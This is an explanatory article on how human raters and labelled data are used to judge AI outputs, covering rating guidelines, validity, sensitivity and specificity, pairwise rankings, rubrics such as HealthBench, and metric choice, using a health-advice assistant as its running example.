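# Human raters and labelled data for judging AI outputs

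## What rating AI outputs involves

Human evaluation of an AI system means asking people to judge samples of its outputs and turning their judgements into a score. Companies use these scores to decide whether a new version is fit for release, and researchers use them to compare systems or test automatic graders. The people who judge the outputs are called raters or annotators. They may be crowd workers paid by the task, contractors with some training, or professionals such as physicians.

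### Why people have to judge

A program can grade some outputs without a human rater, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running code against a set of tests. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a paper on training language models, calls tasks like these verifiable and contrasts them with tasks that have subjective criteria, such as aesthetics or creativity. People who build automatically graded tests try to stick to verifiable tasks. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises them to reject tasks such as "make this game more fun". As a rough check, it suggests that if two experts each wrote a grading program from the task description alone, any answer that passed one program should also pass the other.

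Most questions people ask a health chatbot would fail that check. There are many good ways to tell a parent how to bring down a baby's fever, and too many bad ways to list in advance. The difficulty is mostly about facts rather than taste. Whether a reply could injure the baby depends on what would happen if the parent followed the advice, and no program has access to that. A physician can at least make an informed judgement. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a medical-advice assistant as one of its worked examples. It classes the task as largely open-ended, meaning several different replies may be acceptable, and recommends that clinicians with a detailed rubric (a list of criteria for checking each reply) act as the main judges.

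Such judgement is slow. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. They found automatic grading too complex to rely on, so professionals from each occupation compared the finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The time this takes is one reason developers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model instructed to score another model's outputs. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers from computational-linguistics conferences that used human evaluation on long texts, and half also used AI judges. But someone still has to check whether the AI judge's verdicts match those of competent people, which again requires human labels.

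### From outputs to a decision

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers health questions from the public. Before offering it to more people, the company wants to know how often its replies are unsafe. Staff sample 1,000 replies from the past month, and raters mark each one "unsafe" or "acceptable". This example will recur throughout.

The company first chooses which replies to sample. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, point out that the population and the sampling design determine what the measurements mean, including whether they apply beyond the sample. A random sample of last month's traffic supports conclusions about that month's traffic as a whole. A hand-picked set of difficult questions may be better for finding faults, but the share of bad replies in it is a poor guide to the share in ordinary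 use.

The company must also decide what a rater judges as one item. Here, an item is a user's question together with the assistant's reply, but leaving out earlier conversations can change the verdict. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) gathered 15,555 real health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge scored the replies first on the conversation alone, then with health facts the same user had disclosed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations that had looked safe were judged unsafe for that user once those facts were included. The exact share is open to doubt because clinicians did not do the scoring, but a user's health history can clearly change the risk. For example, advice to fast carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious one for someone with an ulcer.

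The next step is to write the guideline, the instructions raters use to judge outputs. It has to connect a construct, the quality being measured (here safety), to things a rater can see on the page. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) defined a reply as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient when the patient or a caregiver acted on it. They gave physicians concrete examples, such as recommending salty broth during illness, which could harm a one-week-old baby.

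The first draft of a rating guideline rarely settles every case, so careful teams test it. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, domain experts revised the draft, and then two raters independently labelled a pilot batch. The team rewrote the guideline where the two had disagreed and repeated the pilot until agreement was stable, then began full labelling. Two additional raters later labelled a tenth of the data to check whether the guideline also worked for people outside the original pair.

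A label is one rater's recorded judgement of one item. If three raters each judge all 1,000 replies, the company holds 3,000 labels. It can check agreement by comparing different raters' labels for the same reply, usually with a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. It then combines the labels into a single verdict for each reply. The simplest method is a majority vote. Another is adjudication, in which a senior rater or a discussion settles the disputed cases.

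A metric is the rule that turns all these verdicts into one number for a decision. The company might use the share of replies marked unsafe or the share of users who received at least one unsafe reply, and the two can be very different. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, roughly one conversation in five was high-risk, but more than half of the users in every country had at least one such conversation.

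Finally, the company makes its decision, for which it may compare the number with a limit it set beforehand or with the number for an older version of the assistant. Labelling errors affect these two comparisons differently. Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to four chatbots in late 2024 and found that 5% of the best chatbot's replies were unsafe, compared with 13% of the worst's. One physician judged each question and saw all four chatbots' replies to it in random order. A strict physician would therefore have marked down all four alike, which makes the comparison between chatbots fairly trustworthy. The rates themselves are weaker evidence because they depend on how strict the physicians were, and with one physician per question, it is unknown how far a second would have agreed. The chatbots are also several generations old. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff,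 2024) describes a similar pattern in search engine evaluation. Ellen Voorhees found in 1998 that people disagreed about which documents were relevant to a search, but that these differences did not change the ranking of the search systems.

Published studies often follow these steps less carefully, or at least report them less carefully. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the median sample was 170 items and the most common number of raters was three. Only about half of the papers described the instructions given to raters. None used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

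### What makes a label trustworthy

Whether the company can trust its labels depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result, for instance when a second group of raters judges the same 1,000 replies. Validity is the degree to which the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Labels can be reliable without being valid. For example, lay raters might agree almost perfectly that calm, well-written replies are acceptable, yet all miss a dangerous dose. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* similarly notes that user satisfaction may be a valid measure of how helpful a reply seemed but not of whether it was accurate.

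Scoring a rater or a system requires something to treat as the correct answer. Medical researchers call this the reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of reporting rules for studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard free of error. Trevethan (2017) notes in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* that medical writers have increasingly dropped the term "gold standard" because of doubts about the standards' validity.

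The reference standard for AI outputs is often just more labels, from better-qualified people. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) treats the combined labels of a physician panel as a "practical reference standard" for a task that it describes as inherently interpretive. The physicians agreed less about how difficult each question was than about which answers were correct, so the study treats the difficulty ratings as the physicians' perceptions, not as properties of the questions. This caution applies widely, because a comparison with an answer key is, in Soboroff's words, a measurement "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe".

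### The two-by-two table

Say that a panel of physicians studies all 1,000 replies at length, and that the company takes the panel's verdicts as its reference standard, setting aside for now that the panel may err. The panel finds 100 replies unsafe and 900 acceptable. The share of items that truly have the property in question is the prevalence, so the prevalence of unsafe replies in this sample is 10%. A single rater, working alone and faster, has labelled the same replies. Crossing the two sets of verdicts gives four cells:

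| | Panel: unsafe | Panel: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: "unsafe" | 80 (a) | 45 (b) | 125 |
| Rater: "acceptable" | 20 (c) | 855 (d) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Cells a and d hold the replies on which the rater and the panel agree. Cell b holds false alarms, and cell c holds the unsafe replies that the rater missed.

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe replies that the rater marked unsafe:

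sensitivity = a / (a + c) = 80 / 100 = 80%

Specificity is the share of truly acceptable replies that the rater marked acceptable:

specificity = d / (b + d) = 855 / 900 = 95%

Judging a rater requires both sensitivity and specificity. A rater who marked every reply acceptable would be right about 900 of the 1,000 and have a specificity of 100%, but a sensitivity of zero. Neither figure can be worked out from the other. Among the medical tests that Trevethan lists, one for shoulder pain had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%, while one for carpal tunnel syndrome had a sensitivity of 5% and a specificity of 98%.

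People easily confuse sensitivity with what Trevethan calls the positive predictive value, the chance that a reply marked unsafe really is unsafe. Trevethan computes it along the top row of the table as a / (a + b), which here is 80 / 125, or 64%. This rater catches four in five unsafe replies, but more than a third of the warnings are false. Acceptable replies outnumber unsafe ones by nine to one, so even a small error rate among the 900 acceptable replies produces many false alarms.

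The table also shows how simply counting labels can mislead. If the company had only this rater's work, it would report that 12.5% of replies are unsafe, while the panel's figure is 10%. The rater's figure is higher because the rater wrongly flagged 45 acceptable replies but missed only 20 unsafe ones.

The company may need to measure a rater's sensitivity and specificity more than once, because both can change with the replies being rated. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that the sensitivity and specificity of medical tests vary with the setting, the mix of patients and the definition of the reference standard, and there is no reason to expect raters to be steadier. Someone who catches 80% of unsafe replies when most of them recommend an obviously wrong drug may catch far fewer when the replies are unsafe because they fail to ask about pregnancy.

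### Labels for training and labels for evaluation

Developers also collect human labels to train models. They use these labels to change the model, whereas evaluation labels inform a decision about a model that stays the same. In a common training method, developers ask raters which of two replies is better, fit a second model to predict the raters' choices, and then adjust the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* lists such learned preference models among the sources of reward for tasks that a program cannot check.

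The same person could mark the same reply on the same form for training or evaluation, but the two uses have different requirements. Training can often succeed despite a fair number of wrong labels if they are scattered at random among many correct ones. In an evaluation of 1,000 replies, each wrong verdict changes the reported rate by a tenth of a percentage point, and errors in the same direction add up. Developers also have to keep the two sets of labels separate, because good results on questions used to train the assistant don't show how it will handle new ones. Everything below concerns labels for evaluation.

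### A short history

The practice is older than chatbots. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield experiments used human judgements of which documents were relevant to which query to test methods of indexing documents. The Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since the early 1990s, extended the method to collections too large to judge in full. Its assessors read only the documents that the competing systems rank highest, but Soboroff reports that a typical task still takes six contractors two to four weeks. According to *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018), 18 people who knew only English and 18 who also read scientific Russian rated three human and three machine translations for the ALPAC report of 1966, an American review of machine translation. They rated intelligibility and fidelity to the original. *Experts, Errors,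 and Context* (2021) traces how WMT, a recurring translation competition, began in 2006 with five-point ratings of adequacy and fluency, made rankings its official measure from 2008 to 2016, and switched in 2017 to a continuous scale for adequacy. In computer vision, crowd workers confirmed what millions of photographs showed for the ImageNet collection of 2009, and researchers then scored image classifiers against those labels. Preference ratings came with chatbots. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians compared answers to 1,066 consumer health questions by Google's Med-PaLM 2 and by other physicians, and preferred the model's on eight of nine criteria. In the same year the website Chatbot Arena began to let any visitor vote between the replies of two unnamed chatbots.

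## Turning "the right thing" into a question raters can answer

Raters cannot directly observe the safety of a reply. Social scientists have had the same problem for decades with abstract qualities such as democracy and social class, and they call their methods for dealing with it measurement theory. Wallach and colleagues argue that people who evaluate AI systems should borrow these methods. They adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition, an instrument and the scores.

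### From a broad concept to a score

The broad concept is everything people might reasonably mean by a term. For "unsafe health advice", that includes wrong doses, missed emergencies and false reassurance. It may also include advice that frightens people for no reason or sends them for an unnecessary test. The company has to choose among these meanings and write a definition based on things a rater can observe.

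Wallach and colleagues call these observable things indicators, and they want the definition to state how the indicators combine. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The indicators are patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and the measurement is the number of times the patterns occur. Counting makes less sense for safety, because recommending a single lethal dose is enough to make a reply unsafe. The company could instead define a reply as unsafe if it meets any one of three indicators: it recommends a harmful action, it fails to send the user to urgent care when the symptoms call for it, or it calls a dangerous symptom harmless.

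The instrument is whatever the company uses to apply the definition: the raters, the guideline, the form they fill in and the rule for combining their labels. The scores are the labels and the unsafe rate the company calculates from them. The company will probably repeat these steps, since it may find in a pilot that raters cannot apply the definition or that applying it costs too much.

Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets more people debate the definition. A patient or pharmacist may have nothing to say about labelling software but can easily spot an indicator missing from the definition. Wallach and colleagues imagine asking people with disabilities about the definition of demeaning text and learning that it omits an important pattern, calling them "inspirational".

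Many researchers skip the definition. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals for papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, and found 27 papers with 50 such measurements. For 29 of the 50, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt asked whether a post was "offensive" without saying what that meant. Only four of the measurements came with a definition that stated what to include and what to leave out. Desai and colleagues found the same vagueness in instructions for human annotators, although people with the same professional training may at least interpret a vague term in similar ways.

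### Two definitions of "unsafe"

A definition can be explicit and still be only one of several good ones. Suppose an adult asks the health assistant what to take for a knee that is sore after a day of gardening, and mentions no illnesses or medicines. The assistant recommends ibuprofen at the dose on the packet for a few days, and a visit to the doctor if the knee swells or doesn't improve. The company might judge this reply by either of two definitions:

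- **Possible harm:** a reply is unsafe if any part of it could seriously harm someone who might plausibly have sent the question and who acts on the advice.
- **Known facts:** a reply is unsafe if a competent clinician, knowing only what the user wrote, would expect it to cause serious harm.

The reply is unsafe under the possible-harm definition, because a person with sore knees might also have a stomach ulcer or take blood thinners. Ibuprofen can make such people bleed, and the assistant neither asked about this nor warned of the risk. Under the known-facts definition the reply is acceptable, because nothing in the message points to such a risk and most adults can take ibuprofen for a few days.

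Both definitions are defensible. Draelos and colleagues gave their physicians a definition close to possible harm. A public service that cannot see its users' medical records has good reason to want an assistant that asks questions or gives warnings. But almost any advice could harm somebody, so a company that applied this definition strictly might end up with an assistant that buries useful advice under warnings. The known-facts definition judges the assistant on the information it had, but an assistant could do well by never asking for more.

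The choice of definition can greatly change the result. In the earlier two-by-two table, the physician panel found 100 of 1,000 replies unsafe. Suppose the panel used the possible-harm definition and 60 of those 100 were like the ibuprofen reply. Switching to the known-facts definition would cut the unsafe rate from 10% to 4%, without anyone changing their mind about a medical fact. The single rater's errors in that table moved the rate only from 10% to 12.5%. More raters or better training cannot settle which definition is right, because that depends on what the company wants to know. In what follows, the company uses the possible-harm definition because strangers with every kind of medical history use its assistant.

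### Testing whether the scores mean what they should

The company can now ask how well its labels capture the definition, and how well the definition captures safety. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) treats validity as a matter of degree and says researchers have to build up evidence for it. The paper describes seven kinds of evidence from political science, education and psychology. The right-hand column lists tests the company might run.

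| Kind of validity | Question | A test for the health assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | Show a pharmacist 50 labelled replies and ask which labels look odd |
| Content | Do the definition and the form cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Ask emergency doctors how advice can harm people, and check that raters can record each way |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with an established measure of the same thing? | Compare the raters' labels with the physician panel's verdicts |
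| Discriminant | Do the scores track some other quality? | Rewrite replies in a blunter tone with the same medical content, and see whether the labels change |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that were not used to produce them? | Ask users a week later whether they came to harm, and compare replies marked unsafe with the rest |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores bear out what people already know? | Check that an old version with known faults gets more unsafe labels than the repaired one |
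| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | See whether developers who aim for a low unsafe rate produce an assistant that sends everyone to hospital |

Researchers rely heavily on convergent validity. Desai and colleagues found it in more than three-quarters of the 50 measurements they examined, usually as a comparison with human labels. Eight measurements had no validation, and two-thirds of the others relied on a single kind. Such a comparison is only as good as the measure used for comparison. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. The tool's scores would probably agree with those of other tools built on arrest records, even though all of these tools would count false arrests and miss crimes that led to no arrest.

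Failures of content validity can be easier to see, because someone who knows the subject only has to look at the items. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to check AI systems for demeaning or unfair depictions of social groups. All 12 had rejected publicly available tests because the tests did not fit their own systems, and many had also rejected some because the makers never clearly defined what they were measuring. One described a dataset for finding gender bias in hate-speech detectors in which many examples contained words about gender but had nothing to do with bias. We can't tell from these interviews how common such faults are, because there were only 12 participants, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts. But the interviews do suggest that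 leaving a concept undefined puts off the people a test is meant for.

### A precise label for the wrong thing

A well-known example of a precise but invalid measurement comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use software to choose which patients with complex illnesses to enrol in programmes that give extra help. The aim is to pick the patients who will benefit most, and the software's designers reasonably assumed that these are the patients who need the most care. Many of them then measured need by the cost of a patient's care, so the software predicted future costs from past ones.

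Cost is an attractive label because every patient has one, it is exact to the cent, and nobody has to pay a physician to judge it. But it depends on access to care as well as illness, so two equally sick people will have different bills if one can't get appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of these models in 2019, and Jacobs and Wallach use their findings to show what tests of validity can reveal.

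Only 18% of the patients the software selected for extra help were Black. In the table's terms, this is a problem of discriminant validity, because the scores tracked race in a direction that made no medical sense. Black Americans have worse health on average, so they would be expected to need more help. This percentage is weak evidence by itself, because it also depends on who the hospital's patients are. The stronger evidence came from a test of predictive validity. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the actual health of Black and white patients with similar predicted costs. Health was not part of the model, and the Black patients were in worse health. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with the same need, and the software carried this difference into its decisions about who should get help.

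The usual check on such software would have missed the problem. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, computer scientists mostly test how well a model predicts its label on new data, and this model could have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong patients. The health-advice company could make the same mistake by counting complaints. "The user complained" is a precise label that is free to collect, and raters would rarely disagree about it. But users may complain at once about a tone they dislike and never connect the harm from a wrong dose with the assistant.

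### Numerical scales

Once the company has a definition, it has to decide what raters will do with each reply. The simplest option, used in the running example, is to mark it "unsafe" or "acceptable". For more detail, raters can score the reply, compare it with another, check it against a list of criteria or mark the errors in the text.

With a numerical scale, the rater reads one reply and scores it, often from 1 to 5. The company then averages the scores over raters and replies. Each score takes only one reading and one click, and it can show degrees, unlike a yes-or-no label.

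The averages are hard to interpret, however. Four replies rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 for safety have the same average as four replies rated 4 each, but only the first group contains a reply that might kill someone. Scores also depend on how the question describes the quality being rated. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared the ways fluency had been scored in SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. The original annotators saw five summaries at once and scored fluency from 1 to 5, with instructions to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. In three later papers, AI judges scored fluency on the same collection. One paper used a scale from 1 to 3 with its own definition. Another used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100. The last gave no definition and used either a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two summaries. An AI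 judge that matched the human scores under one of these set-ups might not match them under another, so a claim that a judge "agrees with people about fluency" means little unless it specifies the question and the scale.

### Pairwise comparison

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. People often find this easier than giving a score, because they don't have to decide what a 4 means. This produces a record of wins and losses, which the company has to turn into a ranking.

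The usual way is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a positive number called its strength. If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, the chance that a rater prefers A's reply is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose the company compares three versions of its assistant. Version A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with version B, and B wins 60 of 100 with version C. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set C's strength to 1. For B to win 60% of the time against C, its strength must be 1.5, because 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 0.6. For A to win 75% of the time against B, its strength must be 4.5, because 4.5 / (4.5 + 1.5) = 0.75. The model then predicts that A would beat C in 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%, of comparisons, even though no rater has compared them. When raters have judged every pair, usually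 no set of strengths matches all the results exactly, so a computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, ranks chatbots with this model and publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale like the one for chess ratings. On that scale, A would be about 191 points ahead of B because its strength is three times as large.

Each comparison takes longer than a score because the rater has to read two replies. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 3 for three versions to 45 for ten. The company does not have to compare every pair, as long as the comparisons it makes connect every version to the others, directly or indirectly.

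For a decision about safety, the ranking's serious weakness is that it only compares systems with each other. A could beat B three times out of four while both give dangerous advice every day, and if every version got worse by the same amount, the strengths would stay the same. The model also assumes that a single number can describe each system's quality. If raters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, no set of strengths can describe their choices. And raters who must pick the "better" reply will each weigh accuracy against friendliness in their own way unless the guidelines specify which matters more.

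### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into many small questions. The rater decides whether the reply meets each criterion on a list, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026). Physicians wrote the criteria separately for each conversation, and an AI judge normally checks replies against them.

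Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward things a good reply should contain, and negative points penalise things it should not do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring:

score = (points of all criteria met, positive and negative) / (sum of all positive points available)

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through an example from a test of their own company's assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a bleeding joint, that treatment has not stopped it and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

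| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply earns −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have earned 17 points, a score of 0.68. That one sentence is worth 20 points because the physicians both rewarded its presence and penalised its absence.

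Descriptions of the method differ on how to treat a negative score. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* lets a conversation score below zero and restricts only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports the same treatment of the average for HealthBench Professional, a related test that also adjusts scores for the length of the reply. Ravichandran and colleagues instead raise every negative score to zero before averaging, as does Gumus in a separate test modelled on HealthBench. If the haemophilia reply scored −0.12 and a reply in another conversation scored 0.68, the average would be 0.28 by the first method and 0.34 by the second. Raising negative scores to zero gives a harmful reply the same score as a useless one, which is strange in a test of safety. Because the methods differ, scores from different papers may not be comparable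 even when the test has the same name.

Most of the effort comes at the start, when experts write the criteria. After that, each question is narrow, and developers can reuse the rubric on every new version. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, found in a pilot that short lists of criteria missed the core of a case and long ones spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, and the test uses 30. That is three times HealthBench's average, so the right number depends on the kind of case and on how finely the writers divide it.

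The points are harder to justify than the criteria. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians weighted the criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. *GAPS* is a competing test, but the complaint is fair and applies to most rubrics. Points also let good features make up for fatal flaws. In another of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a clinician reports that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is losing oxygen fast. The assistant's reply earned nothing for emergency referral, the most urgent need, but still scored 0.5 because it earned full marks for relevance. Gumus tries to prevent this with large penalties. In that test, which asks AI agents to summarise medical evidence, an agent loses six points for an invented source, more than the five it can earn for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. For the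 health assistant, the company could make any serious danger an automatic failure, regardless of the reply's other points. How much worse one error is than another is a matter for the metric's design.

Raters still need judgement when a question is split into criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians who checked the same HealthBench reply against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A rubric also covers only what its writers thought of, so a reply that is dangerous in a way they didn't foresee loses no points for it.

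### Marking errors in the text

Raters can also mark the exact words that are wrong. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as choosing where each faulty passage starts and ends, then giving it a category from a fixed list. A rater of health advice might highlight "take two tablets every two hours" and label it "wrong dose, major". The score is then a count of errors, usually with major errors weighted more heavily. In one common scheme from translation, a major error counts for five points and most minor errors count for one.

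A highlighted sentence is more useful to a developer than a score of 3 out of 5, because it shows what to fix and not only that something is wrong. But highlighting is slow and requires skilled raters. To find crowd workers who could mark errors in weather forecasts, product descriptions and football reports that AI models had written from data, Kasner and colleagues gave 230 people a qualifying task and kept the best 50. Two raters who notice the same mistake may still disagree about where it begins and ends. In health advice, the most dangerous error is often an omission, such as a missing instruction to call an ambulance. Raters can't highlight missing words, so the form needs a separate place to record omissions.

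Machine translation offers the best evidence that the form of judgement can change the outcome. WMT, the translation competition, had relied for years on overall scores, many of them from crowd workers. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations by the leading systems from the 2020 competition, with the whole document in view. This produced a substantially different ranking from the crowd workers' scores. The professionals also clearly preferred human translations to machine ones, while the crowd workers had scored some machines on a par with people. The comparison changed the raters as well as the form of judgement, so error marking alone may not fully explain the difference. Either way, WMT had been ranking good systems on differences that its raters could not reliably see.

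WMT has since changed its method. Kasner and colleagues report that professional translators in its main 2024 task used Error Span Annotation, in which they marked major and minor errors without sorting them into detailed types, then gave the passage an overall score. This keeps much of the value of detailed error marking but costs less, and marking the errors first makes raters look closely before they choose a score. A company could do the same with health advice by asking raters to highlight anything dangerous before they mark the reply "unsafe" or "acceptable".

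### Writing the guideline

Raters get the definition from the guideline. Wallach and colleagues ask for it to include a description of the concept, a definition of each indicator, examples and counterexamples, and an explanation of how an indicator may look in different contexts. Many guidelines fall far short of this. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of research on computer-generated text, which found that researchers often left their criteria undefined and gave annotators vague instructions, without examples or a clear explanation of the scale.

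Kasner and colleagues had two AI models mark errors in texts with and without the detailed guidelines they had written for human annotators. Without the guidelines, overlap with human markings fell from 0.16 to 0.09 for one model and from 0.23 to 0.19 for the other, where 1 is a perfect match. Both models also marked more errors. The test covered only 84 texts, and people may respond to guidelines differently from AI models. Desai and colleagues mention research in which detailed definitions made a model's labels worse. A longer guideline may not improve labels, so it is worth testing in a pilot.

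The most useful examples are borderline ones, since raters rarely need help with a lethal dose. Under the possible-harm definition, the health company's guideline might include these:

| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends ibuprofen for a sore knee, with no questions or warnings | Unsafe | Someone with an ulcer or on blood thinners could plausibly have asked |
| Gives the same advice, but tells people who have had ulcers, have other illnesses, are pregnant or take other medicines to ask a pharmacist first | Acceptable | The people at most risk have a clear warning |
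| Tells a user with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, but only after six paragraphs on heartburn | Unsafe | The user may act before reaching the advice that matters |
| Tells a healthy adult with a mild cold to see a doctor today | Acceptable | The advice is overcautious but not dangerous; record it as unhelpful |

The first two rows differ by a single sentence, which shows raters exactly what changes the label. The last row keeps raters from letting unhelpfulness affect the safety label. Raters will still meet cases nobody foresaw, and the company can add the most instructive ones as examples.

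Raters also need a "cannot tell" option. Without one, they have to guess, and the company cannot distinguish the guesses from considered judgements. It helps to let raters choose between two reasons, because "the conversation does not contain enough information" points to a problem with the item, while "this is outside my knowledge" means that the item should go to someone else. Raters who think more than one answer is right need a separate option to select several.

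The company has to decide in advance how to count "cannot tell" answers. Suppose raters mark 100 replies unsafe, 860 acceptable and 40 "cannot tell". Leaving out the 40 gives an unsafe rate of 100 / 960, or 10.4%. If all 40 were acceptable, the rate would be 10%, and if all 40 were unsafe, it would be 14%. Leaving them out is harmless only if they resemble the rest, and replies that puzzle a rater probably do not. Desai and colleagues raise the same worry about researchers who discard the items that an AI model refuses to label.

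Wording that seems clear to its author can still fail, so it helps to test a guideline on cases where the correct rating is obvious. Gumus gave an AI judge an empty answer, which should not have met any criterion. For 14 of 30 questions, the judge treated it as a refusal and applied the penalty for refusing. Gumus changed the wording to require an explicit refusal, and the problem disappeared. A human rater might not have made this mistake, but giving raters a blank reply, or one copied from a trusted leaflet, also quickly exposes a badly worded instruction.

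Every such repair changes what the labels mean, so the guideline needs version control. The company should number each version, log what changed and why, and store the version number with every label. Gumus plans something similar for the rubric in *EvidenceAgentBench*. Physicians are marking each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure", every decision goes into a change log, and the wording will be frozen before the final scoring. Without such a record, the company could switch from the known-facts definition to the possible-harm one between two releases, see its unsafe rate rise from 4% to 10%, and blame the new model. If the definition has to change, raters can relabel a sample of the old replies under the new version to show how much of the difference comes from the guideline.

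## Choosing the metric for a deployed system

The best metric for a set of labels depends on what the company is deciding: whether to release a version of the assistant, which of two versions to use, or whether to roll one back. A rollback (withdrawing a new version and restoring the old one) may have to happen within a day, so the company must rely on the figures available by then.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that people should judge a classifier, a system that sorts cases into categories, by the consequences of the decisions they make with it. Researchers seldom do this. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric at the two that were not about health. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*,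 Opitz (2024) searched papers for researchers' reasons for choosing their metrics and found mostly weak or indirect ones.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F-score

The assistant's riskiest task is telling people whether they need emergency care. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 messages from users and judge that 20 describe an emergency. The company then tries three versions of the assistant on all 1,000: the current version, a silent version that never sends anyone to emergency care, and a cautious version that refers people more readily than the current one.

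| Version | Emergencies missed (of 20) | Needless referrals (of 980) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 20 | 0 | 98% | – | 0% | – |
| Current | 5 | 45 | 95% | 25% | 75% | 0.38 |
| Cautious | 1 | 150 | 85% | 11% | 95% | 0.20 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that a version handles correctly. Precision is another name for the positive predictive value, here the share of referrals that were real emergencies. Recall is another name for sensitivity, here the share of emergencies that a version referred. The F-score, or F1, combines precision and recall into a number that is high only if both are:

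F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The most accurate version leaves all 20 people at home, because its 980 correct answers to the other messages outweigh its 20 failures. This can happen whenever failures are rare. Flores and colleagues argue that the problem arises because ranking systems by accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Most people would consider an untreated heart attack worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital.

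*Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) favours F-scores as a summary instead, but they also have problems. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) compared 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, and only F1 had both of the flaws they looked for. A model with wrong probabilities can get a better F1 than one with the right probabilities, and F1 mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly accounting for the consequences of mistakes. F1 also ignores the messages that a version correctly leaves alone, so its value depends on which category the system is meant to find. The current version scores 0.38 at finding emergencies and 0.97 at finding non-emergencies, though its mistakes are the same in both cases. Both F1 and F2, a variant that gives recall more weight, rank the current version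 above the cautious one.

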